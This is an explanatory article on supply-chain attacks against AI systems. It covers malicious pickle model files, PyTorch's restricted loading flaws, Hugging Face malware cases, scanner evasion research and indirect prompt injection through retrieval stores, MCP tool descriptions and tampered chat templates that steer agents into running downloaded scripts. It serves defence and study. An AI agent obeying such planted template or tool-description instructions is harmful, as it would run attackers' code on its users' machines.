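# Supply-chain security for AI models: malicious model files, poisoned data and manipulated tool descriptions

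## What is the AI supply chain, and where can it be attacked?

Supply-chain security is the part of computer security that deals with components an organisation did not write itself. Almost all software contains such components, and an attacker who tampers with one can reach everyone who installs it. AI systems have the same problem and add to it, because much of their behaviour depends on learned numbers, example data, documents, and pieces of English that a model reads while it works, rather than on ordinary program code.

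Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, define the AI supply chain as all the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves a system's artifacts, from the collection of training data to use in production. To gauge its size, they assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. These declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Most of that is conventional software, and conventional attacks work on it. Early in 2026, for example, attackers got into the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library through which applications call language models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, also counts hardware and third-party services as part of the chain. The parts specific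 to AI are the model files, the training data, the documents a system looks up and its tool descriptions.

### A support assistant and its parts

Pellow, an invented company, sells thermostats and wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. It cannot afford to train a model from scratch, so its engineers start on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download models and datasets.

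A downloaded model is a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In a primer on AI terms, the Australian Signals Directorate calls such values parameters and explains that they determine how input becomes output. Smaller files hold the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model handles) and the chat template (which lays out a conversation in the form the model expects). Any file used to distribute a model or part of one is a model artifact.

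To save a model, a program turns the objects in its memory into a string of bytes, which is called serialisation. At start-up, a loading library on Pellow's server reads the saved files once and reverses the process. Some formats hold only numbers and a description of their layout, while others, such as Python's pickle, can run code as they load. After loading, the software that runs the model uses the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template for every answer. These come from whoever trained the model, and sometimes also from a stranger who re-saved it in a smaller format.

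The model writes fluently but can't answer questions about thermostats. Pellow buys 20,000 sample support conversations from a data vendor and fine-tunes the model on them, which means continuing its training on this smaller set to shift the weights towards the answers in it. The engineers can adjust every weight, or freeze the original ones and train a small extra file, an adapter, which works properly only with the base model it was trained for. The vendor's annotators wrote some of the conversations, and others came from sources that the vendor may not list. Vendors can also change how they clean the data without a version number to record the change, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. The training program reads the data before launch, and nothing needs to read it again afterwards because whatever the model learned from it is now in the weights.

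Fine-tuning is an awkward way to teach facts that change every month, such as a returns policy. For these Pellow connects the model to a retrieval store of help documents. Software splits the documents into passages and hands each one to an embedding model, which turns it into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, in such a way that passages of similar meaning get similar lists. When a customer asks something, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the search software compares it with each stored vector *d*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

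cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The system gives the model the question and the *k* highest-scoring passages (for example, *k* = 5). Selecting those passages is called top-*k* retrieval, and the whole procedure is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The passages join Pellow's standing instructions and the customer's question in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time. Pellow's staff wrote most of the help documents, but the company also indexes its suppliers' manuals and the posts on its customer forum, so anyone with a forum account can add text to the store. The embedding model processes a passage when it enters the store, but the language model receives it only when it ranks in the top five for a question. Pellow can change the store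 at any time without changing the weights.

So far the assistant can only produce text. Pellow also wants it to send confirmations by e-mail, which would make it an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools to carry out a task. The engineers find an e-mail tool in a public registry, where developers publish tools. The tool uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). In July, the project that maintains the standard reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

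The exchange between agent and tool follows a fixed order, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down:

1. The client, the program at Pellow that runs the agent, asks the tool's server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns a tool descriptor for each: a name, a description in plain language, a schema of the arguments that the tool takes, and optional annotations, such as a hint that the tool only reads and changes nothing.
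3. The client puts the descriptors where the model can read them, normally in the context window.
4. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments (here the recipient, the subject and the text).
5. The client passes the call to the server, whose code sends the e-mail, and the result goes back to the model.

The tool's developer wrote both the descriptor and the code. The code runs only when the tool is called, but the model reads the descriptor whenever the client includes it in the context, even when nobody needs the tool. The specification also allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so the descriptor the engineers looked at during installation may differ from the one the model reads a month later.

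Instructions and data thus share one context window, and language models are bad at telling them apart. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post on tool annotations, acknowledges that models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an e-mail or a calendar event. If the model follows a planted instruction as though it came from the user, the attacker has carried out an indirect prompt injection. At Pellow, the instruction could be in a forum post, a supplier's manual or the description of the e-mail tool, and it would not have to exploit a bug in the conventional sense.

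### Integrity, provenance and safety

Before the assistant goes live, someone at Pellow will ask whether the engineers have checked the parts. The answer depends on what "checked" means. A part has integrity if it is unchanged since its publisher released it. It has provenance if a trustworthy record shows who made it and how. It is safe if it does no harm in use. Any one of these can hold while the other two fail:

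| What Pellow has | Integrity | Provenance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous uploader's model, malicious from the first day, which arrives exactly as uploaded | yes | no | no |
| A named vendor's dataset, which an intruder edits on Pellow's server after delivery | no | yes | no |
| A harmless model that an unknown person has re-saved with less precise weights | no | no | yes |

Integrity is the easiest property to test. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs it. The downloader then recomputes the hash and compares the two. *Sentry* (2025) explains that a valid signature shows that nobody tampered with the artifact on its way to the user. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that checksums and signatures verify a file only against its source, so a change made before publication passes the check.

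Signatures also protect only the files they cover. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign the weights or the packaged program but not the templates and metadata, because they treat these as interface code they may want to edit. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would protect these files too, but few publishers on open hubs do so.

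Integrity and provenance checks together do not guarantee that a package is safe, as the May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, showed. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reported that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes on npm, the main registry for such libraries. They had got their own code into the project's automated build and extracted the token that identified the project to the registry. This let them release the malware "under a trusted identity", according to the advisory that GitLab carries. The packages came with attestations, which are signed statements of where and how the build took place. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for such statements, found these attestations indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. The attestations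 accurately described the build, but the attackers' code was running inside the build platform that produced them.

Provenance held here in the narrow sense that registries use, though one can object that it also failed, since the record did not show whose code had got into the build. npm's *Generating provenance statements* promises a verifiable link to a package's source code and build instructions, but says this does not guarantee that the package is free of malicious code. SLSA's remedy is stricter isolation, so that one build cannot plant anything in another's cache or access the platform's signing key. This would make the record harder to abuse, but the record still would not show that a package is safe.

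The record is less useful for trained weights than for ordinary software. A sceptic can rebuild many ordinary programs from source and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this fails for models, because graphics processor scheduling and floating-point rounding make two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. An attacker who controls a training cluster could therefore build in a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger) and release the model with valid attestations. If someone retrained the model on clean machines and got a different hash, that would not prove tampering. The Australian Signals Directorate lists reproducible builds among its mitigations for models, in which the developer releases the components with build instructions and the user builds the model and compares a checksum. This advice is sound for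 steps that give the same output every time, such as preprocessing or file format conversion, but for training itself Cesarano and Monperrus seem to be right.

They also divide artifacts into symbolic ones, whose behaviour a person can infer by reading them, and trained ones, where inspection is not enough. Weights are trained artifacts. They count prompt templates as symbolic, which may be too generous, because anyone can read a template but it is harder to know how a particular model will respond to it. The same doubt applies to tool descriptions.

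### What official guidance covers

The Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance on the AI supply chain on 16 October 2025. Agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States collaborated on the March 2026 revision, according to the directorate's summary of it, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The revised guidance covers the chain by component (data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services) and includes a key question for most of the risks, such as how an organisation verifies that nobody has compromised a saved model.

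Most of the Directorate's advice would be familiar to anyone who buys software for a large organisation, such as using reputable sources, keeping a register of approved model versions and demanding a bill of materials (a list of everything that went into the product). Its AI-specific advice includes using file formats that cannot execute code and, since March, quarantining and testing outside data before it enters internal systems.

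The guidance has little information on how often these attacks happen. In October, the Australian Signals Directorate cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from. In March, it replaced that figure with "several organisations". It also removed a sentence describing scanners for malware hidden in models as effective against certain methods, and now tells users to assess such tools themselves.

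Agents get little attention. For them, as for language models generally, the Directorate refers readers to more specific advice, and tool descriptors have no heading of their own. It mentions indirect prompt injection under data poisoning, although Pellow's forum posts and its purchased conversations reach the model by quite different routes. And it maps the guidance as a whole to a single entry, AI Supply Chain Compromise, in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A defender who sorts by component knows where to look, but can still take one attack for another that needs a different control. Five questions help to tell them apart:

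1. Who can write to the part? This includes people further up the chain whose text or files end up in it, and anyone who can change it after the engineers have looked at it.
2. What interprets it? A loading library, a training program and a language model respond to different things in the same material.
3. When does the tampering take effect? A check that runs too early or too late will miss it.
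4. With whose permissions does it act? Programs run under some account and agents hold credentials, and these limit the damage.
5. What must the defender remove to undo it? Deleting the tampered part is enough only if its effect has not already passed into something else.

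## How can opening a model file run someone else's code?

If the model that Pellow downloaded is a pickle file, loading it runs the operations that the file's author put in it. The *pickle* page in Python's official manual warns that a malicious file can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling" (deserialisation) and tells programmers to unpickle only data they trust.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

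Python programmers define new types of object, so a general format for saving objects cannot describe every type in advance. Pickle instead stores the name of a function and the arguments to call it with. When the file is loaded, Python calls the function, which returns the object.

The loader is a stack machine, a simple interpreter that reads operations in order and keeps its intermediate values in a pile, adding or removing them at the top. Many operations just push a number or text onto the stack. One kind imports a named function from a named module (a unit of Python code), and another calls a function with arguments from the stack.

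Suppose an engineer at Pellow pickles the thermostat settings from 18 to 22 degrees. Python can represent these as `range(18, 23, 1)`, where the numbers are the start, the limit and the step, and the sequence stops short of the limit. Apart from some bookkeeping operations, a recent version of the format handles it like this:

| Step | What the loader does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
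| 1 | Pushes the text "builtins", the name of Python's standard module | "builtins" |
| 2 | Pushes the text "range" | "builtins", "range" |
| 3 | Takes both texts off, imports the function they name and pushes it | the function `range` |
| 4 | Pushes three numbers | the function `range`, 18, 23, 1 |
| 5 | Packs the three numbers into one list of arguments | the function `range`, (18, 23, 1) |
| 6 | Takes off the function and the arguments, makes the call and pushes the result | the settings 18 to 22 |
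| 7 | Stops and hands the result to the application | empty |

This file does no harm. But steps 3 and 6 work the same way for any function on the machine, including functions that start another program, delete files or open a network connection. Pickle has no loops or conditions of its own, but an attacker doesn't need them, because a single call can start a program that has them.

The call in step 6 also happens before the application gets anything back, so checking whether the finished object looks like a model is too late to stop the call. A damaged pickle can still be dangerous because the loader carries out every operation that comes before the damage.

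Pickle calls functions by design. If Python's developers removed this ability, pickle could no longer rebuild the thermostat settings or many other harmless objects. Loading an ordinary PyTorch model also requires such calls, to reassemble its arrays. The mistake, if there was one, was using a format suited to a program's own saved data to exchange models between strangers.

### The pickle inside a PyTorch checkpoint

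PyTorch is one of the main libraries for training and running models. It uses pickle by default to save them, as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains. A saved model, or checkpoint, usually has a name ending in `.pt` or `.pth`, and since version 1.6 it has been an uncompressed ZIP archive with these parts:

- `data.pkl`, the pickle, which describes the saved object but leaves out the raw numbers
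- `data/`, a folder of numbered files that hold the raw numbers
- two small files that record the byte order and the version.

So nearly all the bytes in a multi-gigabyte checkpoint are plain numbers, and only a tiny part can execute. An attacker can add a function call inside `data.pkl` without changing the numbers. The model then loads and answers exactly as it did before, so Pellow's engineers would not discover the added call by trying the model out.

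The added code runs inside the process that loaded the file, with that process's permissions. On Pellow's server, it could read whatever the assistant's account can read, such as customer records or the keys to the company's cloud storage. Less obviously, an engineer who opens a model on a laptop gives the code access to their files and passwords, and a job that converts models to another format gives it the build system's permissions.

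### Other files that can carry code

Joblib, a Python library that many people use to save scikit-learn models, saves files with pickle, so everything above applies to them. NumPy's array files normally hold only numbers, but they can also contain pickled objects, which current versions of NumPy won't load unless the programmer enables this.

Keras, another library for building models, has a Lambda layer that can hold any Python function. Saving the model stores the function's compiled code, which runs when Keras rebuilds or uses the layer. Keras does not load such layers from its newer file format unless the user turns off safe mode.

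A repository on a model hub can also contain Python files. Some models have an architecture that Hugging Face's Transformers library doesn't include, so their publishers ship the missing code with the weights. If the user turns on the option `trust_remote_code`, the library downloads this code and runs it. The option is clearly named and off by default, but a user who wants to try a new model often has to turn it on. The code can run whatever format the weights are in, because it is in a separate file.

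In all these cases the software does what its developers intended. Other attacks depend on a flaw.

In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python (CVE-2024-34359) allowed a model's chat template to run code on the user's computer. The library runs models in GGUF format, a single file that holds the weights along with settings such as the chat template. Most templates use Jinja, a small language for filling values into text that also supports loops and expressions. A program can render a template in a sandbox, which limits what those expressions can reach, but llama-cpp-python did not use one. An expression in a downloaded template could use an ordinary value to reach Python's internal functions, and through them the operating system. The hostile expression ran when the library formatted a conversation, which can be some time after the weights have loaded. Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit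 analysis* (2024), published that May, examines the flaw. The library's developers fixed it by adding a sandbox, which protects the computer, but a template can still change what the model says.

A format that contains no instructions can still be dangerous if the program that reads it mishandles memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes an integer overflow in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF models. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a sum that is too large wraps round to a small number. If a program stored sizes in a single byte, which can hold 0 to 255, 200 + 100 would come out as 44. The program would reserve 44 bytes, copy in 300, and overwrite whatever came next in memory. Real parsers use much larger numbers, but an attacker who writes the file can choose sizes large enough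 to cause an overflow.

In llama.cpp, the overflow could make the program read and write outside the memory it had reserved. OSV rates the flaw 8.9 out of 10. An attack is much less certain to work than one using a pickle, because the attacker still has to turn stray writes into working code, and the attempt may only crash the program. Stray reads can also be harmful if they expose data from elsewhere in the process. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) discusses model files as a source of memory leaks.

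| Route | Where the attacker's input sits | When it takes effect | Design or flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib, unrestricted PyTorch loading | Function names and arguments in the model file | During loading | Design |
| Keras Lambda layer | Compiled Python function in the model file | When Keras rebuilds or uses the layer | Design |
| `trust_remote_code` | Python files beside the weights | When the library imports them | Design, once the user has agreed |
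| Chat template without a sandbox | Expressions in the template | When the library formats a conversation | Flaw in the library |
| Memory error in a parser | False or extreme sizes in the model file | Usually during loading | Flaw in the parser |

The last column matters to a defender because a software update can fix a flaw but can't remove a risk that is part of a format's design. Pellow could run the newest version of Python and still lose its cloud keys to a malicious pickle file. A company that has banned pickle and switched to GGUF still has to keep its GGUF parser up to date.

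### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch's developers have tried to keep the pickle format while greatly restricting what a pickle file can do. Their loading function, `torch.load`, has a `weights_only` option that replaces Python's ordinary unpickler with PyTorch's own. This unpickler can import a function only if its name is on a fixed list.

The list is short because plain weights need few functions. According to the comments in Debian's copy of the source file, *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the list includes PyTorch's functions for rebuilding arrays, its type for model parameters and two standard Python containers. `range` is not on the list, so the loader would stop at step 3 of the thermostat example. The mode therefore blocks some harmless files too, but users can add functions they trust to the list.

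Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has used this mode by default unless the programmer supplies a different pickle module. Before that, programmers had to turn it on themselves. The new default protects people who haven't thought about the risk, but it is easy to turn off. When the loader meets an unknown function, it displays an error message saying that rerunning the command with `weights_only=False` "will likely succeed", along with a warning that this can execute arbitrary code and is only for files from a trusted source. PyTorch recommends turning the mode off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object instead of just its weights. An engineer in a hurry may do so without considering where the file came from.

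The restriction itself has also failed. On 18 April 2025, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) disclosed a flaw found by Ji'an Zhou, CVE-2025-32434. Zhou reported that a model file could run commands on the victim's machine even with `weights_only=True`. According to the advisory, PyTorch's documentation had described that setting as safe, and people were using it to protect themselves. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected. Version 2.6.0, which made the setting the default, also fixed the flaw.

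Zhou found a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which corrupts memory. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) dates it to 27 January 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) explains that the restricted unpickler did not properly check that an operation meant for dictionaries (tables of names and values) was applied only to dictionaries, or that the amount of data a file declared matched the amount it contained. An attacker could potentially use the corruption to run code "in the context of the victim's process". PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

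PyTorch's current documentation says only that the mode narrows the opportunities for attack. It warns that a file can still crash or overload the program, and that memory corruption may still be possible. A file can also load without trouble but give the application an unexpected object that causes memory corruption later.

The restricted mode still has value despite two serious flaws in under a year. An attack through ordinary pickle needs no flaw and works on every version, because the weakness is a permanent property of the format. An attack on the restricted mode needs a bug in PyTorch that hasn't been fixed on the victim's machine, and users can remove such bugs by installing updates.

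### Cases on Hugging Face

In 2024 researchers at JFrog, a software-security company, found models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker send commands. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) mentions signs that other researchers had uploaded the models. JFrog's team had doubts about this explanation, because researchers demonstrating a vulnerability usually choose a harmless payload, and a reverse shell puts whoever loads the model at risk.

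In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, described two more models with reverse shells. Their code checked the operating system and connected to a fixed internet address. The models had apparently been on the hub for more than eight months, and Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them. Help Net Security reports that they were PyTorch files in a non-standard archive format that `torch.load` could not open by default, so a victim would have had to unpack them another way first. They did not imitate any popular model. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new method, though one of them, "ballr7", had a name resembling those of JFrog's earlier finds. The case showed that working hostile code could stay on the hub for months, but not that anyone had fallen victim to it.

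Similar files have continued to appear. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes one that was downloaded 108 times in three days, while every scanner on the site either reported no issue or had not yet run. Users could have noticed that the supposed weights took up only 10,240 bytes, far too little for a language model. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) analyses a repository whose name and files presented it as a set of adapter weights. When Ali loaded the files with `torch.load` in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, read sensitive files, collected environment variables (where programs often keep passwords and keys) and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already marked the repository as unsafe, but people could still download it when Ali reported it on 5 May 2026.

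Two days later the security company HiddenLayer found malware in the repository at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The repository imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release, and copied its description almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

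The hostile code was in `loader.py`, a script shipped with the model, and HiddenLayer reported none in the weights. The script first printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested a checksum check, but the function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently.

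Neither a ban on pickle nor `weights_only` would have protected anyone who followed these instructions, because they ran the script directly. A hash of the repository would have helped only a little, because the attackers kept the command elsewhere and could replace it without changing any files on Hugging Face.

The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count should therefore not be reported as a number of victims. The company also found six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April, with nearly the same script. Deleting the model is not enough once the code has run. HiddenLayer recommended that anyone who had run the files on Windows wipe the machine and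 replace every password and key stored on it.

In November 2026, Malspark, a security research group, scanned 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, all with GGUF models. In two of them, the attackers had attached a Windows trojan to the end of the model file, after the weights, where programs that run GGUF models do not read. A tampered chat template made the model begin its answers with a command that would extract and launch the trojan. The user had to run that command, and *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, stresses that loading the model or chatting with it did not start the trojan. The other three repositories contained no trojan, but their templates were designed to make AI agents with command-line access download and run a script. The researcher could not recover the script's contents.

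According to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report by 黃 for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, the attackers had first published clean models, waited for people to download them, and changed the templates only on 26 November, a trick known as a rug pull. 黃 also reports that the five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later. Some of those downloads must have been clean versions, and nobody has published a count of infected machines.

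Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. That is a minimum, because a scan finds only the kinds of tampering it looks for, and hubs had already removed earlier malicious repositories. Some attackers don't use models at all. JFrog found 3,501 demo pages on Hugging Face that led visitors through GitHub to malware disguised as Roblox cheats, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

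In the cases with the most visitors, attackers relied on persuading people to run a script or a command. The files that ran malicious code when loaded had small audiences or looked like experiments. This difference may partly reflect what researchers have searched for, but it suggests that criminals currently find it easier to exploit people than the software that loads models.

### How common are unsafe formats?

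*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 4,023 Hugging Face repositories and found 22,834 model files. Of these, 9,368 used safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and a description of their layout. The study classified the other 13,466, or 59%, as unsafe.

The share of files that could run code simply by being opened must have been lower than 59%, because the study counted every format other than safetensors as unsafe. The three most common of these were PyTorch's pickle-based files, NumPy files and ONNX, a format for exchanging models between libraries. NumPy refuses pickled objects by default, and an ONNX file describes a fixed set of calculations and has no equivalent of pickle's instructions to import and call functions. The study also counted files rather than repositories, and one repository may hold dozens of files.

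*PickleBall* (2025) tracked repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, a sample that better reflects the models people use. Pickle models were still common among them, and their monthly downloads were rising. Repositories that offered only safetensors or GGUF had relatively few downloads. Download counts overstate the number of people at risk, however, because many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors, and a library that prefers safetensors will never open the pickle file. Even so, *PickleBall* predicts that pickle will remain a danger on Hugging Face for the next few years.

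The change is slow partly because someone has to convert the old files. Hugging Face has a tool that converts them automatically and proposes the new copy to the repository's owner, who can accept or ignore it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 83.5% of these proposals remained unmerged. The main obstacle may be that many owners have moved on to other projects and no longer maintain models that people still download. Ignorance is probably not the main obstacle, since the same study found developers discussing pickle's dangers on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face.

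## What stops malicious code in model files?

Pickle files will remain in use for years, so Pellow needs a way to handle the ones it can't avoid. Scanners are the most common control, but also the weakest.

### Scanners with a list of forbidden functions

A scanner reads the operations in a pickle without running them and checks each function the file would import against a list of forbidden functions. It would pass the thermostat file, which imports only `range`, and flag a file that imports Python's function for running shell commands. Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload.

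Such a list can't be complete, because a harmless-looking function can call a forbidden one. Suppose a library has a function `tidy` that takes text and, for a legitimate reason, passes it to Python's function for running code. A pickle that calls `tidy` can do anything the forbidden function can, but the forbidden name never appears in the file. The list's maintainers would have to find every such wrapper in Python's standard library and in any other library a victim might have installed, then check again after each release. The scanner also has to find the pickle, which may be inside an archive inside a compressed file.

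In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured both weaknesses. They traced the code of five frameworks (NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo) from the documented loading functions to the point where pickle takes over, and checked the results by hand. They found 22 loading paths, which differ in the archives and compression around the pickle. For each path they built a test file with an obvious call to the operating system, so any scanner that found the pickle should have recognised the danger. They tested four scanners: the open-source tools PickleScan and ModelScan, and two online services that Hugging Face uses. Nineteen of the 22 paths (86%) got past all four. The best scanner, an online service from the security company Protect AI, covered the other three, some only partly. The researchers also found nine kinds of malformed file that could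 stop a scanner with an error and still load normally. Seven of these got past all four scanners.

Liu and colleagues wrote a program that searched Python's standard library and three popular packages for wrappers, which are functions that pass their input to a dangerous function. A language model then drafted an attack for each candidate, and the researchers ran the drafts to see which worked. With some extra manual work, they found 133 usable functions. Protect AI's service missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all.

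These figures come from files designed to get past scanners, so they don't show how much real malware a scanner misses. Protect AI updated its service after Liu and colleagues reported some of the problems. *PickleBall* includes a test with more ordinary malware, using 82 malicious files that scanners had identified on Hugging Face and two that the researchers built to evade detection. ModelScan missed nine of the 84. The test probably understates how much scanners miss, because scanners had already identified nearly all the files in it.

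JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), published on 2 December, describes three flaws in PickleScan, each rated 9.3 out of 10. Two arose because PickleScan and PyTorch read the same file differently, so the scanner stopped with an error while PyTorch still loaded the model. The third caused PickleScan to label a file "suspicious" instead of "dangerous" if it imported part of a forbidden module. PickleScan's maintainer had already fixed all three in version 0.0.31, on 2 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), the official record of one of the flaws, appeared that month.

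JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, argues that a well-maintained list of forbidden functions is the right balance between security and convenience. Nearly all of the 133 functions got through, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. But JFrog's advice to remove a model if its scan fails for any reason is sound, whichever scanner Pellow uses.

Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan lists a file's imports and leaves users to judge the unfamiliar ones. *PickleBall* describes a model for the flair library that finds names in English text and has been downloaded more than a million times. The scanner marked some of the model's imports as suspicious, and the researchers had to read flair's source code to establish that they were harmless. Few users would do that, and Liu and colleagues expect people who see many false warnings to stop reading them.

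A clean scan proves only that the scanner found nothing on its list in the parts of the file it managed to read.

### Lists of permitted functions

Obscure wrappers don't get malicious code past PyTorch's restricted loading mode, because they aren't on its list of permitted functions. But the mode also blocks some harmless models. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the mode could not load.

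Some library developers turn off PyTorch's `weights_only` mode. Liu and colleagues found that Flair's loading function and NeMo both do this. Anyone who loads a model through these libraries loses PyTorch's protection, even if they never set `weights_only=False` themselves.

PickleBall, the tool that the paper of the same name presents, tries to reduce the breakage by making a separate list for each library:

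1. The program reads the source code of the library that will load the model, starting with the definition of the library's model type.
2. It works out which types of object such a model can contain, then which types those can contain, and continues until it finds nothing new.
3. From this it compiles a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries.
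4. A replacement for Python's unpickler enforces both lists during loading. If a file tries to import anything else, the loader inserts an inert placeholder, which raises an error only when something tries to use it.

The placeholders help because many models contain records left over from training that aren't used to produce answers. Making the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library and needs to be repeated only when the library changes.

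The researchers compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted mode and two scanners on the 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. ModelTracer, one of the scanners, loads a file and monitors what it does, but its list of suspicious actions doesn't include reading or writing files.

| Tool | Approach | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, of 252 |
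|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list, applied to the file's contents | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Forbidden list, applied to the file's behaviour | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | One permitted list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall failed to load 20.2% of the harmless models, compared with 37.7% for PyTorch's mode. The improvement came entirely from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two image-recognition libraries in the YOLO family. PyTorch's mode loaded none of the models from these four libraries but every model from the other 12, while PickleBall failed on two of those. A company that doesn't use the four libraries would gain little from PickleBall. Even with the YOLO libraries, PickleBall blocked more models than it loaded.

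The perfect detection score should also be read with caution, because all 84 malicious files called functions that have no role in loading a model. An attacker who knew the list of permitted calls might try to combine them into something harmful. *PickleBall* reports no known case of this but leaves open whether it can work. A file that loads under such a list has used only functions that the library appears to need, which is much stronger evidence than a clean scan but does not prove the file harmless.

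### A detector trained on examples

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) uses a machine-learning classifier instead of lists. The detector calculates what fraction of a pickle's operations belong to each type. If 10 out of 200 operations are function calls, the fraction for function calls is 0.05. The classifier then compares these fractions with those of known files. For this, the team collected 727 pickle-based files from Hugging Face, turned each one into readable Python code, and labelled 648 harmless and 79 malicious.

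They report their results as F1 scores. If TP is the number of malicious files caught, FP the number of harmless files wrongly flagged, and FN the number of malicious files missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The best version of the detector had an F1 score of 90.01% on its developers' own data, against 7.23% to 62.75% for existing scanners. However, the scanners' scores are for malicious files alone, while 90.01% matches an average of the scores for malicious and harmless files. The published detection rates fit a test in which the detector caught 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. Its F1 score for malicious files alone would then be 28 / (28 + 4 + 2), or about 82%. This is still higher than the scanners' scores, but it rests on only 16 malicious files.

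The more important test used files from a different source. The team trained the detector on their own data, ran it on PickleBall's, and reported a score of 81.22% against PickleBall's 76.09%. Their detection rates do not support this. They say the detector caught 93% of 82 malicious files and passed 60.8% of 255 harmless ones, which means about 76 caught, 6 missed and 100 wrongly flagged:

F1 = 152 / (152 + 100 + 6) ≈ 59%

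PickleBall's 76.09% does follow from its rates. The detector therefore did worse than PickleBall on unfamiliar files, where it flagged nearly two in five harmless models.

The scores for rival scanners are also doubtful. Ohayon and colleagues reported that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in PickleBall's dataset, whereas the PickleBall team reported that it flagged 16 out of 252. The two teams probably ran the tool or interpreted its output differently.

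SafePickle's clearest success was catching all nine files that the team rebuilt from the descriptions in *The Art of Hide and Seek*. The existing scanners mostly failed to read these files. However, the files varied the archives and compression around the pickle, and the team left to future work whether an attacker could fool the detector by changing the mix of operations inside the pickle.

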